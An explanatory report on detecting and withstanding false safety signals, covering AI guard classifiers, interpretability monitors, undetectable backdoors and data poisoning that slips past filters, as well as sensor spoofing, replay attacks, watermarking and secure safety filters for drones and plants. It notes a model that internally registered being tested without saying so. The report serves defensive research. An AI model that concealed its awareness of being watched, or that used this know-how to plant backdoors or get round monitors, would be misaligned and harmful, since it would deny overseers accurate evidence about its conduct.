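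Google has also deployed probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to distinguish from ordinary questions about defending computers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) therefore set the probes' thresholds by weighting false alarms more heavily than missed attacks. Their best probes performed about as well as a full language model at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of requests with the least certain classifications to a language model reduced errors further, although the margin of uncertainty was wide.

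The probes were fragile when real inputs differed from the training data. Those trained on short texts did poorly on long ones, and training on long texts took more than ten times as much compute. A redesigned probe handled length better, but Kramár and colleagues report that their methods did not significantly reduce how often attackers succeed when they adapt to the defence. Probes use little enough compute to make checking all traffic practical, but they are not reliable enough to be the only defence.

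Newer tools are meant to describe a model's internal activity in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to turn activations into a written description and another to reconstruct the activations from it. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have preserved much of the information. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

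This training uses no labels of safe and unsafe content, so false safety labels could not corrupt it directly. But it rewards descriptions that help the second model rebuild the activations accurately, even if they would mislead a human reader. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods.

Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. He also says the need for them is growing because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so a monitor that uses only text may have less evidence to work with.

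Like Lindsey, the UK's AI Security Institute is cautious, warning in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. For now, monitors of a model's internal activity are more useful as a second source of evidence than as a replacement for guards that read text.

### Fast updates or careful ones?

A developer who updates a guard classifier within hours can close a newly discovered gap before many people use it, but has little time to check where the new training examples came from, so attackers can slip in corrupted ones. Waiting for a thorough review gives attackers more time to exploit the gap.

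Huang and colleagues argue that a rapid-response system cannot adapt quickly, perform well on ordinary requests and resist manipulated data all at once. Their experiments support a tension between these aims but do not prove that it is unavoidable. Automated inspection takes little time, and the manipulation-resistant model stopped the one attack they tried on it without adding a human review. A stronger attack might restore the conflict, but how severe the conflict would be is still unknown.

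Developers can also rely less on outsiders' data by finding more of the gaps themselves. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an in-house method for finding jailbreaks that at least matched the combined efforts of its bug bounty participants, who are paid to look for them. The company compared the two on only one type of guard, its biological weapons classifiers. Examples found in-house have a known origin, so they need less vetting, but they will not include every method that outsiders invent.

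How quickly a developer should update the guard depends on what the new jailbreak allows. If it gives reliable help with a biological weapon, closing it immediately is worth a few days of extra false alarms. If it produces only rude jokes, there is no good reason to rush unvetted data into the guard. In the urgent case, a developer could retrain quickly on examples written by its own staff and add outsiders' examples only after inspecting them. This would keep outsiders' text out of the first update, though the guard would probably recognise fewer variations of the attack until the inspected examples were added.

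## When can false safety signals be detected?

Operators can detect a false safety signal if it conflicts with something the attacker does not control, such as another sensor, the known behaviour of the machine or a secret. Engineers can calculate how many sensors an attacker would have to falsify to avoid any conflict. Training data are harder to check because no physical law connects one label to the next. Researchers have also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors escape every practical test of the finished model.

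### How many sensors are enough?

Suppose three identical sensors measure an object's position, and an attacker controls at most one of them. They read 10, 10 and 14 metres. If the object were at 14 metres, two sensors would have to be giving false readings, so it must be at 10 metres.

If a system has only two sensors and they read 10 and 14, it can tell that one reading is false but not which one, so both positions are plausible states. If it has only one sensor, there is no other reading to conflict with a false 14.

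Real machines combine sensors that measure different things, so counting them is not enough. Engineers call a system observable if its readings over time, together with its commands, determine its complete state. It is r-sparse observable if it stays observable after the removal of any r sensors. Suppose an attacker controls at most s of the p sensors and can make them read anything. For a linear system without noise,

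the true state is always recoverable ⇔ the system is 2s-sparse observable,

an attack is always detectable ⇔ the system is s-sparse observable.

*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) gives the recovery condition. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives both conditions.

The number 2s comes from comparing two states that could both explain the readings. Each explanation requires at most s false sensors, possibly different ones, so at least p − 2s sensors are consistent with both states. If any p − 2s sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same. Detecting an attack requires less redundancy than determining the state. To go undetected, an attacker needs a false state that explains every reading without any false sensors, so the p − s genuine sensors must be consistent with both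 that state and the true one.

When sensors are identical, any one of them is enough to determine the state. Detecting s false sensors therefore takes s + 1 sensors in total, and recovering the true state takes 2s + 1. For example, detecting two false sensors takes three sensors, and recovering the true state takes five. Whatever the sensors measure, no method can guarantee recovery once half of them are false.

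The worst case is when the false readings agree with one another. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) shows that a system can often still recover the true state when they disagree. Suppose two of four identical sensors are false and the readings are 10, 10, 14 and 17. The two correct sensors must agree, and only 10 appears twice, so 10 is correct. If both false sensors read 14, there is a tie between 10 and 14, and the system can't tell from the readings which is correct.

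### Attacks that create no conflict

Extra sensors do not always help detect an attack, because it matters what they measure. Suppose a vehicle moving along a line has one position sensor and ten speed sensors. Position readings over time are enough to calculate its speed, but the speed readings cannot show where it started. Without the position sensor, the system is unobservable, so an attacker who controls only that sensor can escape detection.

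In the braking example, suppose the attacker shifts every position reading back by 0.4 from the start. A vehicle that really was 0.4 farther back would produce exactly the same readings, so no algorithm can tell the two cases apart. The speed sensors can't reveal a constant shift, even a large one, but they do rule out a shift that grows over time, because the position readings would then imply a speed that doesn't match the measured one.

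Tan and colleagues simulated a vehicle moving in two dimensions, with a pair of sensors for its position and another pair for its speed in each direction. The attacker falsified three of the eight sensors, each from a different pair. The estimator found four plausible states and could not identify the true one. The three disputed pairs allowed four states rather than eight because position readings also imply a speed, so in one direction a false position was plausible only with the matching false speed.

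That attacker's choice of sensors made the attack detectable. Falsifying only two sensors, by shifting both readings of the same position by the same constant, would have created no conflict. A designer therefore needs to consider which sensors an attacker could reach together, as well as how many.

The theorems do not determine the value of s, the number of sensors an attack can corrupt. One spoofed signal can mislead all three GPS receivers on an aircraft, so s is 3, not 1. A different kind of instrument would add more protection than a fourth receiver.

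Noise also makes detection harder. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) notes that the condition for exact recovery applies to systems without noise. In a noisy system, small false errors can go undetected if they fall within the tolerance for noise, which is why the direction test for safety filters checks for persistent bias.

The calculation can also take too long to finish in time to brake, even when a theorem guarantees that the readings determine the state. Tan and colleagues' estimator checked all 56 sets of five sensors that might be genuine. With 40 sensors, ten of them false, it would have to check about 850 million sets. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) showed that finding the true state is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every system.

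### Testing the system with a secret signal

Old readings, like the recordings that Stuxnet could play back, can pass every consistency check because they are genuine. *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* compares such a replay attack to intruders replaying a security video.

An anomaly detector may react when an attacker starts replaying recorded sensor readings, but the reaction can fade. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues explain in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that under certain control designs, the state estimate gradually comes to match the recording. The detector then raises alarms no more often than it would without an attack.

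Mo and Sinopoli proposed a check that resembles asking someone on a video call to raise a hand. The controller adds a small random variation, or watermark, to its commands:

u = u* + Δu,

where u* is the command it would normally give and Δu is the secret variation. Live readings contain the machine's response to the current variation. A recording contains the response to an old one, so the two do not match.

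The match is statistical, so finding it takes time. Suppose the variation changes each reading by a tenth as much as ordinary noise does. One reading then reveals almost nothing. Over n readings, the total match grows in proportion to n, while chance matches grow only in proportion to √n, so the ratio between them is

0.1√n.

After 900 readings the ratio is 3, which would rarely happen by chance. If the readings are a recording, the match averages zero, so its absence can be detected.

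A larger variation makes detection faster but disturbs the machine more. Engineers often measure this disturbance with a control cost, which combines deviations from the target with the effort used to correct them. The variation increases it in proportion to the square of the variation's size. Halving the variation therefore cuts the increase to a quarter, but the test needs four times as many readings.

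A watermark can substantially worsen control performance. In an example in *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016), the watermark raises the control cost by 40%. The statistical trace of a replay fades to zero without the watermark but stays above a fixed level with it. Weerakkody and colleagues tested watermarks that raised the cost by 10% to 100% on a simulated set of water tanks. In *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (2014), Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli describe their method as improving detection "by conceding control performance".

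An average cost may also understate the risk near a safety boundary, where one large deviation matters more than many small ones. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) takes a first step towards combining watermarks with controllers that give more weight to large losses. A machine that already runs close to its limit may not be able to tolerate the disturbance that a watermark deliberately adds.

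Watermarks reveal readings that an attacker has replaced, but they may not reveal live readings that have only been shifted, because readings with a slowly growing error still contain the response to the watermark. The watermark must also stay secret. Malware that controls both readings and commands, as Stuxnet did, might detect the watermark in the commands and imitate the response.

Weerakkody and colleagues tested a defence against attackers who know how the system works. They added a subsystem to the simulated tanks. Its behaviour depended on the original system and changed in a secret random sequence. An attacker who knew the sequence could change the water levels significantly without being detected, but the test easily detected an attacker who knew only the sequence's statistical pattern. This defence needs additional equipment and sensors, so it would be harder to add to an existing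 plant than a watermark would be.

Engineers have no simple equation for how a camera image should change after a command. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) uses a trained model to predict the change instead. This could extend the check to camera-based machines, though it adds another learned component that may be wrong.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

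A watermark works because engineers know how a tank or vehicle should respond to it. Nobody knows in advance how a trained classifier should respond to every possible input, so a change is easier to hide.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier performs well in the bank's tests, but the company holds a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly. A guard classifier from an untrusted supplier could have the same kind of backdoor, which would let the key holder make harmful requests look harmless.

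"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. For every test that runs in a feasible time,

P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model) ≈ 0.

A test that wrongly flags 1% of clean models would therefore catch only about 1% of backdoored ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two kinds of tester.

| | Tester can only query the model | Tester sees all the weights and training data |
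|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve efficiently |

One of the hard problems in the right-hand column also underlies encryption designed to resist quantum computers, so the assumption is not obscure. In that case, the supplier runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. The data are clean, so inspecting them would not reveal the tampering. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) has since implemented one version in working code.

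The result for testers with full access is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It covers networks with a single hidden layer of random features, whereas developers usually train all the layers of a modern network. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in one version the secret key gives its holder no real advantage, because anyone can efficiently find changes that fool the model at least as well.

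Bogdanov and colleagues avoid both limitations for a class of deep networks. Someone with the backdoor's key can turn any input into a different one that the network treats as almost identical, which could make a dangerous input look safe. Without the key, finding such a pair is infeasible under standard assumptions. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish the backdoored models from clean ones, because the two have almost the same statistical distribution. But the theorem requires a first layer that compresses the input at random and stays fixed during training, and it limits how much later layers can stretch or shrink differences. It does not establish that such a backdoor is possible in the language models that serve as guards.

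*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the idea to already trained classifiers. Its test is to distinguish a backdoored model from a clean model with random noise added to it. A defender with a trusted copy of the original model has an easier task, since comparing the two files would reveal the changed weights.

All these attackers control the training or the finished weights. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only add falsely labelled examples has less power. The model has to learn from the labels which inputs should trigger the backdoor. If it can learn that rule through ordinary training on the attacker's examples, a defender with full access to the model and the same number of labelled examples can learn it too. The attacker cannot use false labels to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

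Experiments on four language models were consistent with the proof. When the hidden rule was easy to learn, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together, and when it was hard, both stayed at chance. But Kaneko's defender starts with labelled examples of inputs that do and do not trigger the backdoor. Collecting these examples may be the hardest part, so the result is more useful for investigating a known attack than for discovering one.

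### When filters miss poisoned data

Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, because spectral tests had caught earlier ones. A spectral test looks for an unusually strong pattern that many poisoned examples create together. Granziol (2026) showed in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* that this pattern can disappear while the poison still works.

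Granziol studied a mathematical model that approximates very wide neural networks. If the poison shifts the model's output by E, the strength of the pattern is

S = R × E²,

where R depends on the model and the data. The test can notice the poison only when S stands out from the background level B, which requires E to be greater than about √(B/R).

Suppose a shift of 1 is enough to change a decision and B is 0.1. If R is 1, the test can detect shifts above 0.32, well below what the poison needs to succeed. If R is 0.01, the test can only detect shifts above 3.2, so a poison can change the decision without being detected. In some nonlinear models R can approach zero, and then no amount of tuning makes this kind of spectral test work.

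In experiments on image classifiers, attacks also succeeded before the pattern became visible. However, the theorem does not cover other tests. Granziol also noticed that the spectral test more easily found one distortion that people could hardly see, which is a good reason to use more than one kind of inspection.

Granziol's proposed defence makes the classifier less sensitive to small input changes. With 2% of the data poisoned, strengthening this defence cut the attack's success rate from 82% to 7% but reduced accuracy from 81% to 75%. Training five times as long raised accuracy to 79%, but the attack then succeeded 71% of the time. A developer who tested only accuracy might welcome the longer training without noticing that it had restored most of the attack's success.

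Filters that read the data can fail as well. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned training text to give language models a hidden liking for a particular person, religion or country. None of the 11 defences tested stopped the attack consistently. In the main comparison, filters caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, even when given a full description of the attack. The same kinds of filter had caught every poisoned example in several older attacks.

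That detection rate is about as low as the filters' false-alarm rate on clean data. A filter that removes equal shares of poisoned and clean examples leaves the proportion of poison unchanged, so it does no better than deleting examples at random.

Rewriting the text helped only a little. After a tenth of the data was randomly deleted, one model answered "Ronald Reagan" to 80% of questions about its favourites. After another model paraphrased every example, the figure was still 60%. Models trained on clean data almost never gave that answer.

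This is strong evidence against relying on filters alone, but it does not show that a small amount of bad data can defeat them. The main datasets contained only poisoned examples, and the attack weakened as the share of poisoned examples fell. The researchers also planted a preference rather than a safety failure, and they did not test guard classifiers or cost labels.

Examining the trained model sometimes worked better than examining its data. Direct questions raised suspicion in every test of the basic attack, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. They were much less effective when the preference appeared only after certain words.

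### Evidence from outside the test

Other evidence may still reveal a false signal that one kind of test provably cannot detect. No comparison of position and speed readings can expose a constant shift in position, but a driver who looks out of the window may notice it. At Washington, the direction of the replies provided evidence that they were false, which the reported distances could not do.

For training data, the most useful outside evidence is often provenance, a record of where each example came from and who has changed it. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records with audits of the dataset and the trained model. If one source later proves malicious, the record shows which examples to remove, even if no filter flagged them. Examples of the trigger collected after the incident could also make Kaneko's reconstruction possible.

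If a customer doesn't trust a model's supplier, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest requiring a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the agreed training algorithm. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, which the customer could provide. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This approach suits customers who know how to train the model and only need computing power, but it is much less useful to those paying for the supplier's expertise.

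Briefly retraining a delivered model does not reliably remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can build a network that standard further training does not change at all, so any backdoor in it would survive. But a customer who sees that training has no effect would have good reason to reject the model, even without finding a backdoor.

Bogdanov and colleagues propose using their kind of backdoor as a signature. Only the trainer could produce the proof, and anyone could check it by running the model on two inputs. The signature could expose a supplier that passes off someone else's model as its own, but it could not show that the original trainer was honest.

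## How can a system stay safe when some of its signals may be false?

A system can stay safe without identifying its false signals if it uses only commands that would be safe in every situation that could have produced its readings. Tan and colleagues built a safety filter on this principle and tested it on a drone. The drawback is that the filter also guards against situations that are not real, which an attacker can exploit to slow or stop the system. Designers can reduce this drawback by making signals harder to falsify and by choosing carefully what the system does when it cannot determine which situation is real.

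### One command for every plausible state

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) divides safety filters for uncertain states into two families. One evaluates a single state estimate and adds a margin for error, like the buffers described earlier. The other chooses a command that is safe for every state the system might be in. The second approach suits sensor attacks better when nobody knows in advance how large the estimation error might be.

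Tan and colleagues' filter takes the whole-set approach. Like the estimators described earlier, it assumes only that at most s of the system's p sensors are false. At each moment, it works through four steps:

1. The filter lists every group of p − s sensors.
2. For each group, it looks for a state that would explain the group's recent readings, given the commands the system has carried out. It finds the smallest error d for which some state matches all those readings to within d. If d is greater than d_max, the largest error that ordinary noise can cause, it discards the group. Otherwise, it uses the system's equations to calculate what that state would have become by now.
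3. It widens each remaining state into a region, to allow for noise. The region's size is proportional to (d_max + d)/m, where m measures how strongly the group's readings respond to a change in the state.
4. It picks the command closest to the one the controller wants, among those that satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x) for every state x in every region.

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the largest share of its margin that the system may lose in one step. In practice, the filter checks the centre of each region and adds enough margin to cover the rest of it.

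At least one of the groups contains only genuine sensors, so the true state is in one of the regions as long as the noise stays within d_max. A command that is safe for all the regions is therefore safe for the true state, even if the filter never determines which region contains it.

In the braking example, suppose the vehicle has a trusted speed sensor that reads 0.8 and two position sensors, at most one of them false, that read −0.5 and −0.9. Both positions are plausible. At this speed, the earlier condition u ≤ h/x₂ − 1 becomes

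u ≤ −2.5x₁ − 1.8,

which gives the same limits as before, u ≤ −0.55 for the nearer position and u ≤ 0.45 for the farther one. Only commands up to −0.55 satisfy both, so the vehicle must brake at more than half strength. If it is really at −0.9, this braking is needless. Averaging the two readings would be worse, because it would give −0.7 and permit any command up to −0.05, which is almost no braking for a vehicle that may be at −0.5.

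Noise makes the filter stricter. If a genuine position reading can be wrong by 0.04, the vehicle might be at −0.46, and the limit tightens to −0.65. A third position sensor that also read −0.9 would show that −0.5 was false and remove the needless braking.

### The drone tests

In 2025, Tan and colleagues tested the filter in a flight simulator and then on a real quadrotor. The drone repeatedly flew a square route close to the edge of a square safe area. In the simulation, the edges of the area were 6 units from its centre and the sides of the route were 5.7 units from it. In the real flights, these distances were 3 and 2.8.

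The secure filter used eight readings, two of position and two of speed along each of two horizontal axes, and assumed that at most one was false. Each test began with an ordinary safety filter. The researchers then falsified one position reading and later switched on the secure filter.

| False position reading | Ordinary filter, simulation | Ordinary filter, real flight | Secure filter, both |
|---|---|---|---|
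| Fixed at one value | Left the safe area | Left the safe area | Safe |
| Scaled down | Left the safe area | Left the safe area | Safe |
| Shifted by a constant | Stayed inside | Left the safe area | Safe |
| Random noise added | Stayed inside | Stayed inside | Safe |

The shift was harmless in the simulation, probably because it was only a twelfth of the distance from the centre to the edge. In the real flights, it was half the distance to the edge.

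With the secure filter on, the drone resumed its normal route after the fixed and scaled readings, but it kept well away from one side of the area when the readings were shifted. The filter can probably rule out a fixed or scaled position because it does not match the drone's measured speed. A shifted position is consistent with that speed, so the filter probably has to keep both the true and the false position inside the area.

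The real flights were an easier test than an actual attack would be. The second set of readings was an exact copy of the first, whereas genuine readings from two real sensors would differ slightly. The researchers also falsified one copy in software, after the drone had computed its position. Spoofing the GPS signal itself would have changed both copies and violated the assumption that only one reading was false. Tan and colleagues plan to test independent estimates and physical attacks on the sensors.

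### When no command is safe for every state

The filter's guarantee holds only while some command satisfies all the conditions. In the braking example, a plausible position of −0.3 would require a command of −1.05, which is beyond full braking at −1. Conditions can also contradict each other. If one sensor places a car at the left edge of a narrow lane and another places it at the right edge, satisfying both conditions would require steering right and left at once.

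For such cases, the drone had a fallback command of zero velocity, which should make it stop and hover. Tan and colleagues do not report how often the drone used it, so it is unclear how much the filter and the fallback each contributed to safety in the tests.

A system can stay safe if it has enough redundancy to recover its true state, as described earlier. Tan, Ong and colleagues proved in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) that a safe command then always exists for a suitable safe set. With less redundancy, designers generally have to assume that a safe command exists.

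One simulated vehicle had five sensors, two of which gave false readings. A remote controller that used only those two steered the vehicle out of a safe band, while a filter that used all five kept it inside. Any three sensors were enough to determine the vehicle's state, except when it stood still or kept driving exactly parallel to one of the axes. The protection from redundant sensors can therefore depend on how a machine is moving.

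A designer can also choose a boundary that requires less information. In Tan and colleagues' earlier example of a vehicle with eight sensors, one false sensor can prevent the system from determining the vehicle's position but not its speed. A designer can therefore guarantee in advance that the vehicle will stay within a speed limit, but the theorem behind this guarantee does not cover a limit on position.

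*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) reports a similar effect in a simulated mobile phone network of six cells, where software shifts load between cells and a safety monitor checks for overload. The monitor could tolerate one false measurement channel when it had to protect every cell separately, and three when it had to limit only the network's total load.

Limited braking or steering power also makes it harder to stay safe. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves that at least one safe controller exists despite such limits and an imprecise state estimate, provided the estimate lies in a suitably reduced safe set. This result addresses estimation error in general, so it does not remove the conflict between two very different plausible states.

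### Saving computation

Checking every group of sensors takes too long when there are many sensors, as the earlier example with 40 sensors showed. In *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) avoid this by splitting the system's motion into simpler parts and, for each part, keeping every value that is consistent with enough sensors. They then combine the most dangerous values from all the parts, even if no single group of sensors is consistent with that combination.

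This method can overestimate the danger but never underestimate it. In a simulation with 11 sensors, five of them giving false readings, the exact method had to consider 462 groups. The faster method also kept the system safe, although its commands differed somewhat more from the controller's original commands. It does not yet account for measurement noise, so it could not simply replace the filter on the drone.

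### Making signals harder to falsify

All these guarantees depend on the assumption that an attacker can falsify at most s sensors. If the attacker can falsify more, the true state may not be among the plausible ones. Several engineering measures help keep the number of vulnerable sensors low.

**Different kinds of sensor** help if no single attack can affect all of them. A barometer measures height using air pressure, so a false GPS signal does not change its reading. A hidden connection between sensors can remove this protection, for example if a navigation computer has already used GPS to correct the barometer. Designers can find such connections only by tracing each signal back to its physical source.

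The position of trusted sensors can matter as much as their number. In Al-Eryani's network, six channels relied on reports from phones, which an attacker might control, and the others were counters inside the base stations. With two counters in neighbouring cells, the monitor could tolerate two false channels, but only one if the counters were far apart. With three counters, it could tolerate false reports on all six phone channels. A different arrangement might work better in another network, so engineers have to calculate the effect for each design.

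**Separate safety equipment** protects a plant from an attacker who takes over its ordinary controls but cannot reach its safety system. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry, is built around this separation. The TRITON attackers reached the safety controllers anyway, so separate hardware is not enough if an attacker can reprogram both systems over a network. Separation also gives little protection against a false reading if both systems use the same pressure transmitter.

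Agencies from seven countries applied similar reasoning to AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes, in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They prefer that a plant send data out to an AI system without giving it standing access to the plant's network. They also want a person involved wherever AI actively controls equipment, and they say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their main reason is that such models are unreliable and can invent information, so the advice would apply even without an attacker.

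Keeping AI in an advisory role helps only if operators question its advice. The agencies suggest training staff to check the advice against other evidence, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

**Authentication** codes reveal changes to a reading, and they also expose replayed old readings if they cover the time or a counter. They work only while the key stays secret, and they cannot show that a reading was true in the first place. Al-Eryani gives the example of a phone whose owner deliberately causes a poor connection. The phone reports the connection accurately and the report passes every cryptographic check, but the network is reacting to a staged condition.

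US agencies encourage stricter checks in CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026). WaterISAC's summary for water utilities, *CISA Guidance* (2026), describes the approach as ending automatic trust and continually validating access by identity, context and risk. According to the trade magazine 24x7, safety requirements and old equipment often limit what a plant can change. For example, an old transmitter may be unable to sign its readings. Engineers can add a device that signs them, but the readings are still unprotected on the cable between the two.

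**Physical limits** work without data. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure against it is high enough, so a false reading cannot keep it shut. In the braking example, a motor that cannot drive the vehicle faster than 0.5 limits the stopping distance to 0.125, compared with 0.32 at speed 0.8.

Such limits are the strongest of these protections where they apply, because an attacker has to tamper with the mechanism itself. They work only if the danger depends on something a simple mechanism can limit and someone maintains that mechanism. A speed limiter cannot stop a car from hitting a pedestrian at low speed, and no comparable mechanism exists for a chatbot's answers. Because the limits are fixed, they also restrict the system when there is no danger.

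### Protecting labels and tests

A developer can store each version of the training labels with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The person responsible signs the hash with a secret key, and the developer records which version each model learned from. If someone later relabels dangerous steps as safe, the hash no longer matches, and the developer can compare the labels with the signed version to list the altered ones. Both retraining and unlearning require this list.

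Signing the labels helps only if they were correct when signed, since a signature on a false label shows only who vouched for it. If the safety rule is explicit, the developer can check the labels by recalculating them from an independent record. For example, if a driving step is labeled safe but a separate log shows that the car broke the speed limit, the label is wrong. Developers can't use a similar calculation to check labels that depend on judgment, such as whether a chemistry question is dangerous.

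The agencies' AI guidance covers part of this problem. It tells plant owners to control who can view and modify their training data, and to protect the data from deliberate and accidental poisoning.

Developers can detect false labels that their own records don't show by using an independent test set, which contains examples that were not used in training and were labelled by people who did not label the training data. In the earlier example, the agent's recorded cost was 0.1 but its true cost was 1, and correctly labelled test runs would expose that gap almost immediately. This method depends on the attacker being unable to influence the test labels, so a developer who gets them from the same supplier as the training labels gains little.

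Even a sound test set may be too small. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of dangerous cases, a tester needs about 300 such cases without a miss, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Showing fewer than 0.1% takes about 3,000. Real dangerous events are usually too rare to supply that many cases, so testers have to simulate many of them, and the result applies only to dangers like the ones they simulated. The result also means less if developers keep adjusting the monitor until it passes the same test.

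The agencies advise testing AI first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems that are not in production. They also ask operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real dangers.

### Choosing a safe default

A designer also has to decide what the system does when its readings do not settle whether it is safe. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, D the harm from continuing if it is, and S the harm from stopping if it is not. If stopping would prevent the harm from a real danger, it is the better choice when pD > (1 − p)S, or

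p > S/(D + S).

If a needless stop does a thousandth as much harm as the accident that stopping is meant to prevent, the system should stop when the probability of danger is above about 0.1%. If a needless stop does half as much harm, the threshold rises to 33%.

When a signal is suspect, stopping is usually a suitable default for a small drone or a chemical plant, where a needless stop mostly wastes time and money. An aircraft has to keep flying, using instruments that do not depend on the suspect signal. Stopping can also be dangerous for a car in fast traffic, or for a water utility whose pumps maintain pressure in its pipes.

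A drone needs some true readings even to hover, because it cannot hold still without measuring its own motion. In Tan and colleagues' real flights, the false data did not reach the flight controller that stabilised the drone. If an attacker had falsified that controller's own readings, the drone might have drifted despite a command of zero velocity. The fallback must also be powerful enough to undo what the software it replaces has already done, so Al-Eryani requires it to have more control over the system than that software.

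For industrial AI, the agencies recommend a fallback to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for switching. Plants may not be able to sustain manual control for long. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, as The IT Nerd reported in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). The agencies also warn that relying on AI can erode the skills staff need for manual work. A plant that names manual control as its fallback should therefore practise it for longer than a single shift.

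### When the attacker wants the system to stop

A cautious default lets an attacker halt the system. In the braking example with two position sensors, a single reading close to the forbidden point makes the vehicle brake, even if that reading is false.

Al-Eryani proved that if a safe state and an unsafe one can produce the same readings, any monitor that uses only those readings must sometimes interrupt a safe system or miss an unsafe one.

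Some monitors handle uncertainty about the system's state better than others. Al-Eryani compared several under the same attack, in simulations without measurement noise. One monitor chose a single plausible state, which happened to be false. It never switched to the fallback, and the network overloaded. A second monitor switched at step 5, as soon as it could not identify the state. A third switched at step 13, when some plausible state came close to the limit. It kept the network safe and let the system run normally for longer.

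The third monitor worked only because it updated its plausible states. A version without this update switched to the fallback at step 18, two steps after the network had overloaded. Even with the update, an attacker who could push the network close to its limit could trigger the fallback at will.

*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes a less cautious approach. The system continually estimates the probability that each sensor is under attack, makes small test movements when it is unsure, and disables the sensors it considers most suspect. This could avoid much needless braking, but safety then depends on the system's judgement of which states are likely, rather than being guaranteed for every plausible state. If that judgement is wrong, the system may disable a genuine sensor and rely on a false one.

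Slowing down is often a better first response than stopping. If the vehicle in the braking example were moving at 0.4 instead of 0.8, even the nearer position of −0.5 would permit every command up to full acceleration. The vehicle could continue slowly for a while, giving an operator time to find out which sensor was wrong. This does not work for an aircraft, which needs speed to stay in the air. Where neither slowing nor stopping is safe, the designer has to add enough independent sensors to identify the true state, because a cautious default could cause the harm the attacker wants.
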